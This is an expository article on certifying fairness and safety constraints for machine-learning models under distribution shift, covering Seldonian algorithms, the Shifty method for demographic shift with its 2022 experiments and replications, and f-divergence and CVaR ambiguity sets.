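# Ambiguity sets for certifying fairness and safety constraints under unknown distribution shift

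## Certified constraints and what a changed population does to them

A fairness or safety constraint on a machine-learning model is a limit on a measurable harm, such as how often a diagnostic model misses a tumour or how much a model's approval rates differ between men and women. Developers can check on data whether a model stays within the limit, and statistical theory lets them attach a confidence level to the result. That confidence level applies only to the population that supplied the data. The model may exceed the limit on a different population, for example when a hospital adopts a model built in another city or when a university's applicants change from year to year.

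An ambiguity set is a collection of probability distributions, usually ones that lie close to the training data in some stated sense. Because nobody knows beforehand exactly how the distribution will change, the developer looks for a guarantee that holds for every distribution in the set. Below, P is the training distribution, which is unknown and produced the available sample, and Q is the deployment distribution, which describes the cases the model handles in use.

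### A constraint with a failure probability

The guarantee for P alone comes first. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a family of algorithms that they call Seldonian, after a character of Isaac Asimov's. The user supplies a measure of harm, a limit τ and a failure probability δ. Write g(θ) for the harm that model θ does on P, minus τ, so that a positive g(θ) means a broken constraint. An algorithm a, which turns a dataset D into a model a(D), must then satisfy

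Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Only the dataset D is random here. For any one model θ, g(θ) is a fixed but unknown number, so it makes no sense to call that model fair "with probability 95%". The limit δ applies to the procedure. If one drew many datasets from P and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 100δ% of the runs would return a model that breaks the constraint. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts this guarantee with those of conformal methods, which bound the expected loss.

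To meet the condition, the algorithm splits the data. It trains a candidate on one part, by whatever method the designer likes. On the other part, which played no role in training, it computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's harm. If the bound is at most τ the algorithm returns the model, and otherwise it returns "no solution found". For a harm between 0 and 1 and m held-out cases, Hoeffding's inequality supplies such a bound:

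average harm on the held-out cases + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

If τ = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, a candidate that harms 7% of 2,000 held-out cases has a margin of 0.027 and a bound of 0.097, so it passes. With 500 cases and the same harm rate, the margin grows to 0.055 and the candidate fails. Student's t-test usually gives a tighter bound, but it relies on the sample mean being close to normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use such approximations quasi-Seldonian.

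The split matters because a search that also used the held-out cases would favour models whose harm looks low on those cases by luck. Thomas and colleagues note that the chance of returning a bad model could then rise as high as δ times the number of models under consideration, so at δ = 0.05, twenty models are enough to leave no guarantee. Their regression algorithm keeps 80% of the data for the test, while *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) divides the data evenly and leaves the best proportion to future work.

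"No solution found" counts as satisfying the constraint. An algorithm that always returned this would be valid but useless, so a method must also be judged by how often it returns a model. The convention suits cases where there is a fallback, such as a doctor's existing treatment plan. Refusal is sometimes unavoidable. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025), which applies the same scheme to demographic parity, notes that there may be no useful algorithm that can meet the condition when the limit, δ and the dataset are all very small. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) extended the scheme to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They measure harm as the expected score that a learned cost model assigns to the responses, and their held-out data are prompts.

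### Three constraints

Let Ŷ = 1 be the favourable decision, Y the true outcome and G the group a person belongs to. Three constraints will recur.

- Demographic parity limits the difference in favourable decisions between groups, |Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1)| ≤ τ. If a model approves 80% of one group and 40% of the other, the gap is 0.40.
- Equalized odds makes the same comparison among people with the same true outcome, once for Y = 1 and once for Y = 0. If a lender's model approves 90% and 85% of the two groups' good payers, and 10% and 25% of their defaulters, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.15.
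- A failure-rate limit concerns a single rate. If a tumour classifier may miss at most 0.1% of malignant tumours, one that misses 3 in every 2,000 breaks the limit.

Definitions of equalized odds vary, and the same model can pass under one and fail under another. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) applies the limit to each gap separately, so the lender's model fails at τ = 0.12. *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* (Mandal, Deng and colleagues, 2020) averages the two gaps, which gives 0.10, so the model passes.

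### How a model passes on P and fails on Q

Suppose a model fails on 2% of the people in group 0 and 12% of those in group 1, and the limit on the overall failure rate is 5%. Group 1 makes up a fifth of the training population, so the overall rate there is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%, and the model meets the limit. In the deployment population the groups are equally large, so the overall rate is 7% and the model exceeds the limit, even though its failure rate within each group is unchanged.

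Demographic parity, by contrast, compares approval rates between groups, so changing only the groups' sizes cannot alter the gap. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, work through a model with the approval rates of 80% and 40% above. As the second group grows from none of the population to all of it, the overall approval rate falls linearly from 80% to 40%, but the gap between the groups stays at 40 percentage points.

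A change in the population's mix on one attribute can change a fairness comparison on another. Suppose a model approves 50% of men in both cities and the countryside, but 50% of women in cities and 30% in the countryside, and that both places have equal numbers of men and women. If 90% of people live in cities, the model approves 48% of women, 2 percentage points below the rate for men. If the share of city dwellers drops to 40%, it approves 38% of women and the gap grows to 12 points, so a model that met a 5-point limit before the change now violates it.

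Real data can produce swings of this size. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, Mandal and colleagues took a classifier with a parity gap of at most 0.02 and reweighted the records until the gap was at least 0.2, although the distribution of each feature looked almost unchanged. They used linear programs to search for harmful weights, so the result doesn't show how often such changes occur. Giguere and colleagues, whose Shifty algorithm targets changes in group shares, ran a less adversarial test on US census data. They constrained fairness between races and then cut the share of one sex from 32.4% to 15%. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms satisfied their constraints on the training distribution but frequently violated them after the change.

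### Sampling error and shift

A held-out test can go wrong in two ways. The empirical distribution of the sample, P_n, differs from P because the sample is finite, and Q differs from P because the world has changed or someone is using the model elsewhere. The upper confidence bound accounts for the first difference with a margin that halves when the sample is four times as large. More data from P does not reduce the second difference. In the two-group example, an unlimited sample would bring the bound down to 4%, but the failure rate in deployment would still be 7%. Thomas and colleagues listed guarantees under a slightly different future distribution among their open questions.

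Researchers sort shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. With X for the features, the main kinds are these:

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | the distribution of X | Y given X and G | incomes in a region move with the economy |
| Label | the distribution of Y | X given Y and G | a disease is more common in one region than another |
| Demographic | the proportions of the groups | everything within each group | the share of women rises |
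| Concept | Y given X | often the distribution of X | an illness takes a new course as treatments change |

The table follows Barrainkua and colleagues except in the row for demographic shift. They define that shift by the changed proportions alone, and the requirement that nothing changes within a group comes from Giguere and colleagues, whose groups need not be the ones the fairness constraint compares. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) adds dependence shift, a change in the association between the outcome and the sensitive attribute. Barrainkua and colleagues think most real shifts combine several kinds.

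Which constraints a shift can violate depends on what it leaves unchanged. Under label shift, as defined in the table, the distribution of features stays the same among people with the same outcome and group. A model's error rates within each group therefore stay the same, so equalized odds still holds. Demographic parity may fail, because a group's approval rate is an average of the rates for its good payers and defaulters, weighted by their shares of the group, and those shares can change by different amounts in different groups.

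### The worst case over an ambiguity set

If the developer knew Q, the remedy would be to reweight the data and test again. Usually the developer knows only roughly what Q might be. Let 𝒬 be an ambiguity set, the collection of deployment distributions for which the guarantee must hold. The constraint becomes

sup over Q in 𝒬 of (the harm of θ under Q) ≤ τ.

A certificate is a computed upper bound on the left-hand side, the worst-case harm over 𝒬. If the true deployment distribution belongs to 𝒬, its harm cannot exceed that worst case, so a certificate of at most τ proves that the constraint holds in deployment. The certificate guarantees nothing about distributions outside 𝒬.

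In the two-group example, let q be the share of group 1. The failure rate is 0.02 + 0.10q, which reaches the 5% limit at q = 0.30. The same model with the same data therefore passes if the ambiguity set lets q range from 0.10 to 0.30, but is refused certification if the range extends to 0.35, because the worst-case failure rate is then 5.5%.

Ambiguity sets appeared in optimisation theory before they appeared in fairness research. Thomas and colleagues describe "ambiguous chance constrained programs", in which the distribution is unknown but belongs to a known set, and the constraint must hold for every distribution in that set. They judged the existing versions too restrictive for their problems, mainly because those versions assume convex objectives and particular families of distributions. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) applies the idea to group fairness by maximising the expectation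 of a fairness function over an ambiguity set around P. With a finite sample, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data from P, return either "no solution found" or a model whose worst case over 𝒬 is within τ.

### Conditional rates as linear conditions

Finding the worst case means maximising over distributions, and how hard that is depends on how Q enters the harm. Most constraints of interest are conditional. A false-positive rate for women, for instance, is an average over women whose true outcome is negative. Let H be the harm in a single case, E the event that the case counts, 1_E its indicator (1 if E occurs, 0 if not), and 𝔼_Q the expected value under Q. Then

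𝔼_Q[H | E] = 𝔼_Q[H·1_E] / Q(E).

Q appears above and below the line, so the ratio is not linear in Q. The constraint, however, only compares the ratio with τ. If Q(E) is positive, multiplying both sides by it gives 𝔼_Q[H·1_E] ≤ τ·Q(E), and since Q(E) is itself the expected value of 1_E,

𝔼_Q[H | E] ≤ τ  if and only if  𝔼_Q[(H − τ)·1_E] ≤ 0.

The right-hand condition bounds the expected value of one fixed function. Expected values are linear in the distribution, so a half-and-half mixture of two distributions gives the average of their two values. Certifying the constraint only requires checking that the largest expectation of (H − τ)·1_E over 𝒬 does not exceed zero.

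Suppose the false positive rate among women must not exceed 20%, and a population of 10,000 includes 3,000 women whose true outcome is negative. The model wrongly flags 540 of them, a rate of 18%. Each of the 540 contributes 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 to the sum, each of the other 2,460 contributes −0.2, and everyone else contributes nothing. The total is −60, or −0.006 per person, so the constraint holds because the total is negative. The per-person value has the same sign as the true slack of −0.02, but it is smaller because the slack is multiplied by the 30% of people who count toward the rate. When few people count, the linear form is therefore close to zero even if the rate is well within its limit.

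This treatment generally fails for a difference between two conditional rates. Demographic parity compares 𝔼_Q[H | E₁] with 𝔼_Q[H | E₂], and each has its own denominator. Multiplying through by both denominators leaves products such as Q(E₁)·Q(E₂), which are quadratic in Q, so finding the worst distribution is generally no longer a linear problem. Mandal and colleagues avoid this by fixing the group proportions, which makes the denominators constant. A linear program can then find the worst reweighting of the sample. They repeat this over a grid of possible proportions, which grows exponentially with the number of groups, and keep the worst result.

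Another method bounds each rate separately and combines the bounds, as Giguere and colleagues do for constraints built from several rates. This is valid but can be very loose, because the two bounds may come from different distributions. Suppose a model approves 50% of women and 60% of men in cities, and 30% and 40% in the countryside, again with equal numbers of men and women in both. The gap is 0.10 whatever the share of city dwellers. If that share may lie anywhere between 40% and 90%, women's approval rate can be as low as 38% and men's as high as 58%. Combining these separate bounds gives a gap of 0.20, which no population in the set has.

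### Where the approaches part

The main ways of defining 𝒬 differ in how conservative they are, how the user chooses the size of 𝒬, and what guarantees they can provide from a finite sample.

A conservative certificate sets a bound far above any harm that occurs, so acceptable models fail certification. Taturyan and colleagues quantify this problem for sets that contain every distribution within a given Kullback-Leibler divergence, or radius, of P. If a group makes up half the training data and its share in deployment may be anything from 10% to 90%, the radius must be at least 0.37. A set that large also contains distributions that change the features and outcomes within each group, and Taturyan and colleagues argue that these irrelevant distributions then determine the worst case.

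The ambiguity set's size is hard to choose because the developer has no data from Q, which would settle the question. An interval for a group's share of the population is easy to interpret, and a census office could help set it. Someone must also justify a radius such as 0.37, which has no obvious meaning.

Finally, the worst case is over distributions around P, but the developer has only P_n. A shift can give great weight to groups that are rare in the sample. In one experiment on Brazilian university records, Giguere and colleagues allowed a racial group to grow from 0.2% of the students to as much as 30% after deployment. That group has fewer than a hundred members in the full set of 43,303 records, and a certificate for the shifted population would depend largely on them.

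## The case for modelling demographic change explicitly

A developer who wants a certificate for a future population has to make assumptions about that population. Group shares are one of the few characteristics that people outside machine learning already measure and forecast. Barrainkua and colleagues mention the European Union, where refugee movements and internal migration changed the non-native share of the population within a few years. A university can look at its past applicants and state that women will make up between 40% and 60% of the next intake, and others can challenge that range with evidence.

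If only the group shares can change, the worst-case failure rate is also limited to that of the worst group. Suppose again that the model fails on 2% of group 0 and 12% of group 1. Even if the user knows nothing about the future and permits any shares from 0% to 100%, the worst-case failure rate is 12%. It can be higher if the set also allows changes within the groups. The search for the worst case also involves few variables, since k groups have only k − 1 free shares.

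All of this depends on the strong assumption that nothing changes within a group. Giguere and colleagues built Shifty on this assumption in 2022 and described Shifty as the first technique to give high-confidence fairness guarantees under demographic shift without any data from deployment.

### The set and its assumptions

Let T be the demographic attribute whose shares may change. It need not be G, the attribute that the fairness constraint compares. Write p_t for the share of group t under P and q_t for its share under Q. Giguere and colleagues assume the following:

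1. At least one share changes, so q_t ≠ p_t for some t.
2. Within each group everything else stays the same, so Q(X, Y, G | T = t) = P(X, Y, G | T = t) for every t.

The first condition only requires that there is a shift, and the guarantee would hold without it. The guarantee does depend on the second condition. The user adds an interval [a_t, b_t] for each group's future share, and the ambiguity set contains every Q that satisfies the second condition and has its shares inside the intervals. A user who knows the future shares exactly sets a_t = b_t, and this case is called known demographic shift. With wider intervals, the shift is unknown.

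### Reweighting the held-out cases

The held-out test needs the average harm under Q, but every held-out case comes from P. Shifty multiplies the harm in each case by a weight that depends only on the person's group. For a conditional rate 𝔼[H | E], the weight is

φ(t) = Q(T = t | E) / P(T = t | E),

the group's future share of the cases that count, divided by its present share of them. To see why this works, split the deployment rate by group:

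𝔼_Q[H | E] = Σ_t 𝔼_Q[H | E, T = t] · Q(T = t | E).

Within a group nothing has changed, so 𝔼_P can replace 𝔼_Q inside the sum. Writing Q(T = t | E) as φ(t) · P(T = t | E) then gives

𝔼_Q[H | E] = Σ_t 𝔼_P[H | E, T = t] · φ(t) · P(T = t | E) = 𝔼_P[φ(T)·H | E].

The average of φ(T)·H over cases from P is therefore an unbiased estimate of the harm under Q. Bayes' theorem turns the weight into something that the developer can compute:

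φ(t) = P(E | T = t) · q_t / ( P(T = t | E) · Σ_s P(E | T = s) · q_s ).

The user supplies the shares q, and everything else in the formula is a property of P. Developers must estimate those properties from the sample, which adds an error that the confidence bound does not include. Every group must also have a positive share in the training data, because reweighting cannot make up for a group with no records.

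The formula simplifies to φ(t) = (q_t / p_t) · P(E) / Q(E). An unconditional rate counts every case, so the weight is q_t / p_t, the ratio of the new share to the old. In the Adult census data, one sex makes up 0.324 of the records and the other 0.676. If these shares move to 0.661 and 0.339, each record from the first group gets a weight of 0.661/0.324 ≈ 2.04 and each record from the second gets 0.339/0.676 ≈ 0.50.

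For a conditional rate, the weights also depend on how common E is in each group. Suppose the rate concerns Black people, who form 14% of the growing group and 8% of the other. The shift raises their share of the population from 9.9% to 12.0%, so both weights shrink by the ratio of those figures, to about 1.70 and 0.42.

### The Student t bound

Shifty-ttest, the version that Giguere and colleagues tested, applies Student's t-test to the weighted values. If E occurs in N of the held-out cases and s(q) is the standard deviation of the weighted harms in them, the upper bound for shares q is

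U(q) = average of φ(T_i)·H_i + t · s(q) / √N,

where t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. As in the ordinary test, the confidence level is exact only for normal data, and the error shrinks as the sample grows.

Suppose a model harms 10% of the growing group and 4% of the other, the limit is 7%, δ is 0.05, and there are 10,000 held-out cases that match these rates exactly. At the training shares, the average harm is 5.9% and the upper bound is 6.3%, so the model passes an ordinary Seldonian test. Reweighting the cases to shares of 0.661 and 0.339 raises the average to 8.0% and the bound to 8.6%, so the model fails. The margin grows from 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points because the larger weights fall on the group with more harm, which increases the variance of the weighted values. A sample of the same size drawn from Q would have a margin of about 0.45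 points. Hoeffding's inequality, which does not assume normality, would give a margin of 2.5 points because the weighted values can now be as large as 2.04.

### The largest bound over the permitted shares

When the user gives intervals, Shifty computes the largest value of U(q) over all permitted shares and compares it with τ. Because this maximum covers infinitely many confidence bounds, each of which can fail with probability δ, the procedure may seem to need a union bound. A union bound divides δ among the bounds so that all of them hold at once.

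It needs none, because only one of the bounds has to be right. Let q* be the true deployment shares. Nobody knows them, but they are one fixed point in the set and do not depend on the sample. The bound U(q*) lies below the true harm with probability at most δ. The maximum is never smaller than U(q*), so it can lie below the true harm only when U(q*) does:

Pr( 𝔼_Q[H | E] ≤ max over q of U(q) ) ≥ Pr( 𝔼_Q[H | E] ≤ U(q*) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

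The only harm a bad bound at some other q can do is raise the maximum, which makes the test stricter. Testing many models on the same held-out data, however, weakens the guarantee, because the algorithm is then searching for a low bound.

The argument requires the true maximum. Giguere and colleagues approximate it with simplicial homology optimisation, a numerical method that converges to the global optimum, but if the search stops too early, a model that should be refused could pass. For a single rate, this risk is avoidable because U is a convex function of the groups' shares among the cases that count. Its largest value therefore lies at a corner of the permitted set, and with two groups it is enough to check both ends of the interval.

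Shifty does use a union bound when a constraint combines several rates. Demographic parity, for instance, needs an interval for each group's approval rate. Shifty divides δ among these intervals so that they hold jointly, then computes the range of values the whole expression can take. That range can be very loose, as in the example of cities and countryside, and the Shifty paper names tighter bounds as a strong candidate for future work.

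To avoid candidates that are sure to fail the held-out test, Shifty-ttest minimizes an estimate of the error after the shift, plus a penalty for models whose bound on the training part of the data is too high.

### The 2022 experiments

Giguere and colleagues used two datasets. The first, Adult, covers 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, and they kept only those recorded as Black or white. The task was to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000. The constraint compared races, while the proportions of men and women changed. The second dataset covers 43,303 students in Brazil, and the task was to predict from entrance exams whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0 out of 4.0. The constraint compared the sexes, while the proportions of five racial groups changed.

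On each dataset the authors ran one known shift and one set of intervals:

| Data and group | Training share | Known shift | Interval for unknown shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex 1 | 0.324 | 0.150 | 0.162 to 0.661 |
| Adult, sex 2 | 0.676 | 0.850 | 0.338 to 0.838 |
| Brazil, race 1 | 0.006 | 0.300 | 0.004 to 0.304 |
| Brazil, race 2 | 0.871 | 0.600 | 0.610 to 0.909 |
| Brazil, race 3 | 0.054 | 0.050 | 0.038 to 0.338 |
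| Brazil, race 4 | 0.067 | 0.048 | 0.047 to 0.347 |
| Brazil, race 5 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 to 0.301 |

The intervals are illustrative and do not come from a forecast. The paper constructs them by shrinking the interval 0 to 1 towards the training share. It states that the Adult intervals keep a quarter of the original width, but those in the table keep half. A quarter would give 0.243 to 0.493 for sex 1. In both datasets the known shift lies slightly outside the intervals, so the experiments with intervals do not cover it as a special case.

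Each setting had 25 trials, with δ = 0.05 and training sets of different sizes. The authors tested five constraints: demographic parity, disparate impact (the lower approval rate must be at least 80% of the higher), equalized odds, and two that each compare a single error rate across groups. The baselines were ordinary Seldonian algorithms and three fairness methods without a guarantee under demographic shift: Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and RFLearn. For the interval experiments, the authors searched separately for the permitted shares that made each trained model look worst, and evaluated the model at those shares.

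Shifty's failure rate, the proportion of trials in which it returned an unfair model, stayed within 5% after the shift in every experiment, while the ordinary Seldonian algorithms often exceeded 5%. On Adult with a known shift, RFLearn and Fairness Constraints returned unfair models in every trial under both demographic parity and disparate impact, both before and after the shift. Fairlearn did the same under disparate impact, a constraint it was not designed for. But Fairlearn was consistently fair on one of the error-rate constraints on Adult, and on the Brazilian data both Fairlearn and RFLearn often had failure rates near 5%.

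A failure rate counts small and large violations equally, and RFLearn's models exceeded the demographic parity limit of 0.05 by an average of only 0.0175. Also, 25 trials are too few to confirm a 5% limit at 95% confidence, since even a setting with no failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 11%. The evidence for the guarantee rests more on the proof and the consistent results across many settings than on any single failure rate.

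With a known shift on Adult, Shifty needed slightly more data than the ordinary Seldonian algorithms before it reliably returned a model. In every experiment, it returned "no solution found" more often when the demographic shares were known only to within intervals than when they were known exactly. On the Brazilian data, it mostly returned no solution for equalized odds and the two error-rate constraints, even with a known shift. The paper attributes this to strict limits, and every baseline also broke those constraints too often. The size of the shift probably contributed. Raising race 1 from 0.6% to 30% of students gives its records a weight of 50. For a rare harm that is equally common in all groups, the test then needs about fifteen times as many records as it would with a sample drawn directly from the shifted population. For the known shift on Adult, it needs only about 14% more.

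The paper's introduction claims no loss of accuracy compared with models that carry no fairness guarantee, given enough data, but the results section reports a minor loss. With intervals, Shifty was sometimes much more accurate than the baselines after the shift, because it had trained for the shifted population.

Two teams repeated the work in 2023. In *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023) reran the original code, which took 80 hours. Their results supported the fairness guarantee, but they could not confirm that it came without a loss of accuracy. Shifty and the baselines use different classifiers and optimisers, so a difference in accuracy is hard to attribute to the guarantee. Buchner and colleagues also found that some settings in the code differed from those in the paper, so it is unclear whether the Adult intervals in the table are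 the ones used for the published curves.

Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023) added a new dataset and a different classifier in *A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"*. According to the notes published with their code, Shifty never returned an unfair model and lost about 3% in accuracy. They did not find enough evidence that more data reliably prevents Shifty from returning "no solution found".

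### When the guarantee fails

None of the original experiments used a real change in a population. Giguere and colleagues treated each dataset as the whole population, drew training sets from it at random, and created the deployment population by reweighting the same records group by group. The distribution within each group therefore stayed the same, so any excess failures would be due to the algorithm. The experiments test the statistics and the optimisation, but they do not measure how often real shifts satisfy the assumption.

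The authors note that the guarantee can fail if the distribution within a group defined by the chosen attribute T changes, or if the true shares fall outside the user's intervals. The t-test may also be too inaccurate for very small datasets, where they recommend confidence intervals without approximations. They add that a valid guarantee is of little use if the chosen definition of fairness misses the harm that matters.

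Change within a group is the most serious of these, since Barrainkua and colleagues expect most real shifts to combine several kinds. Suppose a lender's model approves 90% of good payers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, and 70% of each group are good payers. Both groups then have an approval rate of 69%. If a large employer closes and the proportion of good payers in one group falls to 50%, that group's approval rate drops to 55%. This creates a gap of 14 percentage points without changing either group's share of the population, so intervals for those shares would not detect it.

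*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) measured effects of this kind by changing each group's base rate, the proportion of positive outcomes, while keeping the distribution of features given group and outcome fixed. For models trained so that their internal features reveal little about a person's group, the demographic parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. For those trained to hide the group only among people with the same outcome, it rose from 0.01 to 0.32, while the equalized odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) focuses on base rates that change differently across groups.

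The guarantee can cover some of these cases if T is finer, because the proof doesn't require T to be a demographic attribute. The lender could let T be the combination of group and outcome, which has four values. The second assumption then says only that the distribution of features stays the same among good payers in each group and among defaulters in each group. A rise in defaults becomes a change in the shares of the four values, which the same weighting handles. But the lender must state intervals for all four shares, which requires estimating future default rates that aren't in census data, and the smaller groups lead to larger weights and wider margins.

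Not all later Seldonian work addresses distribution shift. Chittepu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Shifty, use the same held-out t-test for language models but assume that prompts in deployment follow the same distribution as in training. They note that this assumption could fail if harmful prompts that were rare in training become common, or if users rephrase prompts to evade detection. If developers can sort prompts into types, Shifty's weights could correct for a rise in the harmful types, but not for rephrasing, which changes what the prompts within a type look like.

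*Conformal Policy Control* uses the same kind of reweighting for an AI agent whose own behaviour changes. The method weights each past case by how much more or less likely the new policy is than the old one to take the action in that case. If the environment stays the same, the developer can compute these ratios exactly from the two policies and does not have to forecast anything.

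## The case for f-divergence sets

Intervals on demographic shares protect only against changes in the shares of the groups that the developer listed. An f-divergence set needs no such list. It contains every deployment distribution that can be obtained by reweighting the training population, as long as the weights are no more uneven than a single number, the radius ρ, allows.

With the χ² divergence and a radius of 0.1, for example, a group that is half of the training population can make up between 34% and 66% of the deployment population. A group with a 10% share can grow to 19.5%, and one with a 1% share to 4.1%. A group here is any collection of cases, such as people with two jobs or borrowers who will default, even if nobody recorded who belongs to it.

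This breadth is the main argument for f-divergence sets. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the example of speech recognisers that work badly for people with minority accents. Developers often have no label for such a group and no data from a population in which it is larger. A reweighting can change features, outcomes and group shares together, so the developer doesn't have to decide which will change. A large enough ball also contains any demographic shift. Taturyan and colleagues find the Kullback-Leibler radius needed to cover an interval of group shares by checking its two endpoints, which is sufficient because the divergence is convex.

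### The definition and the χ² bound

Let w be the density ratio of Q to P, so that w = 2 for cases that are twice as common in deployment as in training. The average of w under P is 1. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence of Q from P and the ball of radius ρ are

D_f(Q‖P) = 𝔼_P[f(w)]  and  𝒬 = { Q : D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ }.

If Q equals P, then w is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. The χ² divergence, which has f(t) = (t − 1)², is the variance of the weights.

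The harm under Q is 𝔼_P[w·H], so finding the worst case means choosing the weights. Write μ and V for the mean and variance of the harm under P. Because the weights average 1,

𝔼_P[w·H] = μ + 𝔼_P[(w − 1)(H − μ)].

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most the square root of 𝔼_P[(w − 1)²] · V, and the first factor is at most ρ. The worst-case mean is therefore

μ + √(ρV),

which the weights w = 1 + √(ρ/V)·(H − μ) attain. They grow in a straight line with the harm.

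If a model fails on 5% of cases, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. With ρ = 0.1, the worst-case failure rate is 0.05 + √(0.1 × 0.0475) ≈ 0.05 + 0.069, or about 11.9%. The worst-case distribution weights failures by 2.38 and all other cases by 0.93.

The formula is exact only while these weights are non-negative. For the 5% model that is true up to ρ = 19, where the ball first contains a population on which the model always fails. If some weights would be negative, μ + √(ρV) is still a valid upper bound, but no distribution reaches it. Duchi and Namkoong give the exact value in all cases as the minimum over η of

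η + √(1 + ρ) · √( 𝔼_P[(H − η)₊²] ),

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Only harms above the level η count, so the worst case depends on the upper tail of the harm. Their definition of χ² includes a factor of ½, so a radius of 0.05 in their paper is 0.1 here.

### Other divergences

If the harm is either 0 or 1, every f-divergence leads to a one-line calculation. Because f is convex, it's cheapest to give all failures one weight and all successes another. If the failure rate is p under P, the worst-case rate is the largest q for which

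p·f(q/p) + (1 − p)·f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ρ.

| Divergence | f(t) | Worst-case failure rate when p = 5% and ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| χ² | (t − 1)² | 11.9% |
| Total variation | half the distance between t and 1 | 15.0% |
| Kullback-Leibler | t ln t | 17.3% |
| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | 26.7% |

To interpret a radius, one therefore needs to know which divergence it uses and sometimes which convention, since some authors halve the squared Hellinger distance. The next section covers certificates that use the Hellinger distance to limit the shift group by group.

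Even when harm takes many values, the worst-case shift under total variation is simple. It moves a fraction ρ of the population from the least harmful cases to the most harmful ones. If harm lies between 0 and 1, mean harm can rise by at most ρ.

The other divergences need the general dual formula, which Duchi and Namkoong take from earlier work in optimisation. It replaces the search over distributions with a search over two numbers, λ and η:

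worst-case mean = min over λ ≥ 0 and η of 𝔼_P[ λ·f*((H − η)/λ) ] + λρ + η,

where f*(s) is the largest value of st − f(t) over all t. For Kullback-Leibler one can solve for η by hand, which leaves

min over λ > 0 of λρ + λ·ln 𝔼_P[exp(H/λ)].

The worst weights are proportional to exp(H/λ), so they rise exponentially with the harm.

Every choice of λ and η in the dual gives a valid upper bound, and the search only tightens it. Stopping the search early can therefore lead to rejecting a good model, but not to certifying a bad one. Shifty's numerical search over group shares lacks this guarantee.

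### The worst subpopulation of a given size

A radius of 0.1 is hard to picture. A related set has a more concrete parameter, the fraction α of the training population that the smallest relevant subpopulation makes up. The set contains every Q with w ≤ 1/α, so no case becomes more than 1/α times as common. The worst-case mean over this set is the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance:

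CVaR_α = min over η of η + 𝔼_P[(H − η)₊] / α.

If the ambiguity set contains every distribution whose density ratio to the original distribution is at most 1/α, the worst-case expected harm equals the average harm in the worst-off fraction α of the original population. For a model with a 5% failure rate, the worst-off half contains all the failures and has a rate of 10%, while the worst-off twentieth has a rate of 100%. Duchi and Namkoong show that this set is a limiting case of the f-divergence ball, with an f that is zero for density ratios up to 1/α and infinite above that.

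The two kinds of set overlap but are not identical. A subpopulation that makes up a fraction α of the population has a χ² divergence of 1/α − 1 from the whole, so a ball of radius 0.1 contains only subpopulations that cover at least 91% of the population. The radius must be at least 1 to include every subpopulation that covers half. The worst-case failure rate over the ball of radius 1 is 26.8%, far above the 10% for the worst half, because the ball also contains distributions that give a few cases more than five times their original weight. Duchi and Namkoong prove that the worst case over any f-divergence ball equals a worst-case mixture of CVaR values for different α, but they describe establishing an exact link between the radius ρ and α as challenging.

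### Learning for uniform performance

Control theorists and econometricians studied worst cases over Kullback-Leibler balls before machine learning researchers used f-divergence balls. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, used f-divergence balls around the sample to account for sampling error. The radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the worst-case mean acts as an upper confidence bound on the mean under P. Duchi and Namkoong instead keep the radius fixed, so the ball represents a change in the population that more data cannot remove.

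The method chooses the model parameters that minimise the worst-case loss over the ball around P_n. Each training step finds the data weights within the ball that maximise the current model's loss, then improves the model on the reweighted data. Cases with high losses count for more, whichever group they come from.

In one experiment, they trained a classifier on images of handwritten digits, with up to 10% replaced by typed digits that were not marked as typed. When typed digits made up 10% of the training data, the robust method cut the error on typed test digits from 2.1% to 0.6%. When they made up 0.1%, it cut the error from 12.1% to 10.4%. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. These figures are for a radius of 100 in the χ² scaling used here, which is large enough to include every subpopulation of at least 1%.

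A second test was to identify a dog's breed from a photograph, with five guesses among 120 breeds. For the hardest breed, the robust method raised accuracy from 3% to 17%. Overall accuracy also rose, from 28% to 38%, though a method that trades average performance for worst-case performance should not raise it. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that the robust objective also reduced overfitting, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of robustness.

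Certifying fairness requires bounding the worst case of the fairness measure itself, because a model with a low worst-case loss can still violate a fairness constraint. For example, a lender's model can have small losses on everyone and still approve one group more often, if that group repays more often.

### Mandal and colleagues

In 2020 Mandal and colleagues started the study of classifiers that stay fair when the training data are reweighted. Their ambiguity set contains every possible weighting of the training records, with no radius to limit it, so it includes every f-divergence ball around P_n. They left sets with a bounded f-divergence to future work.

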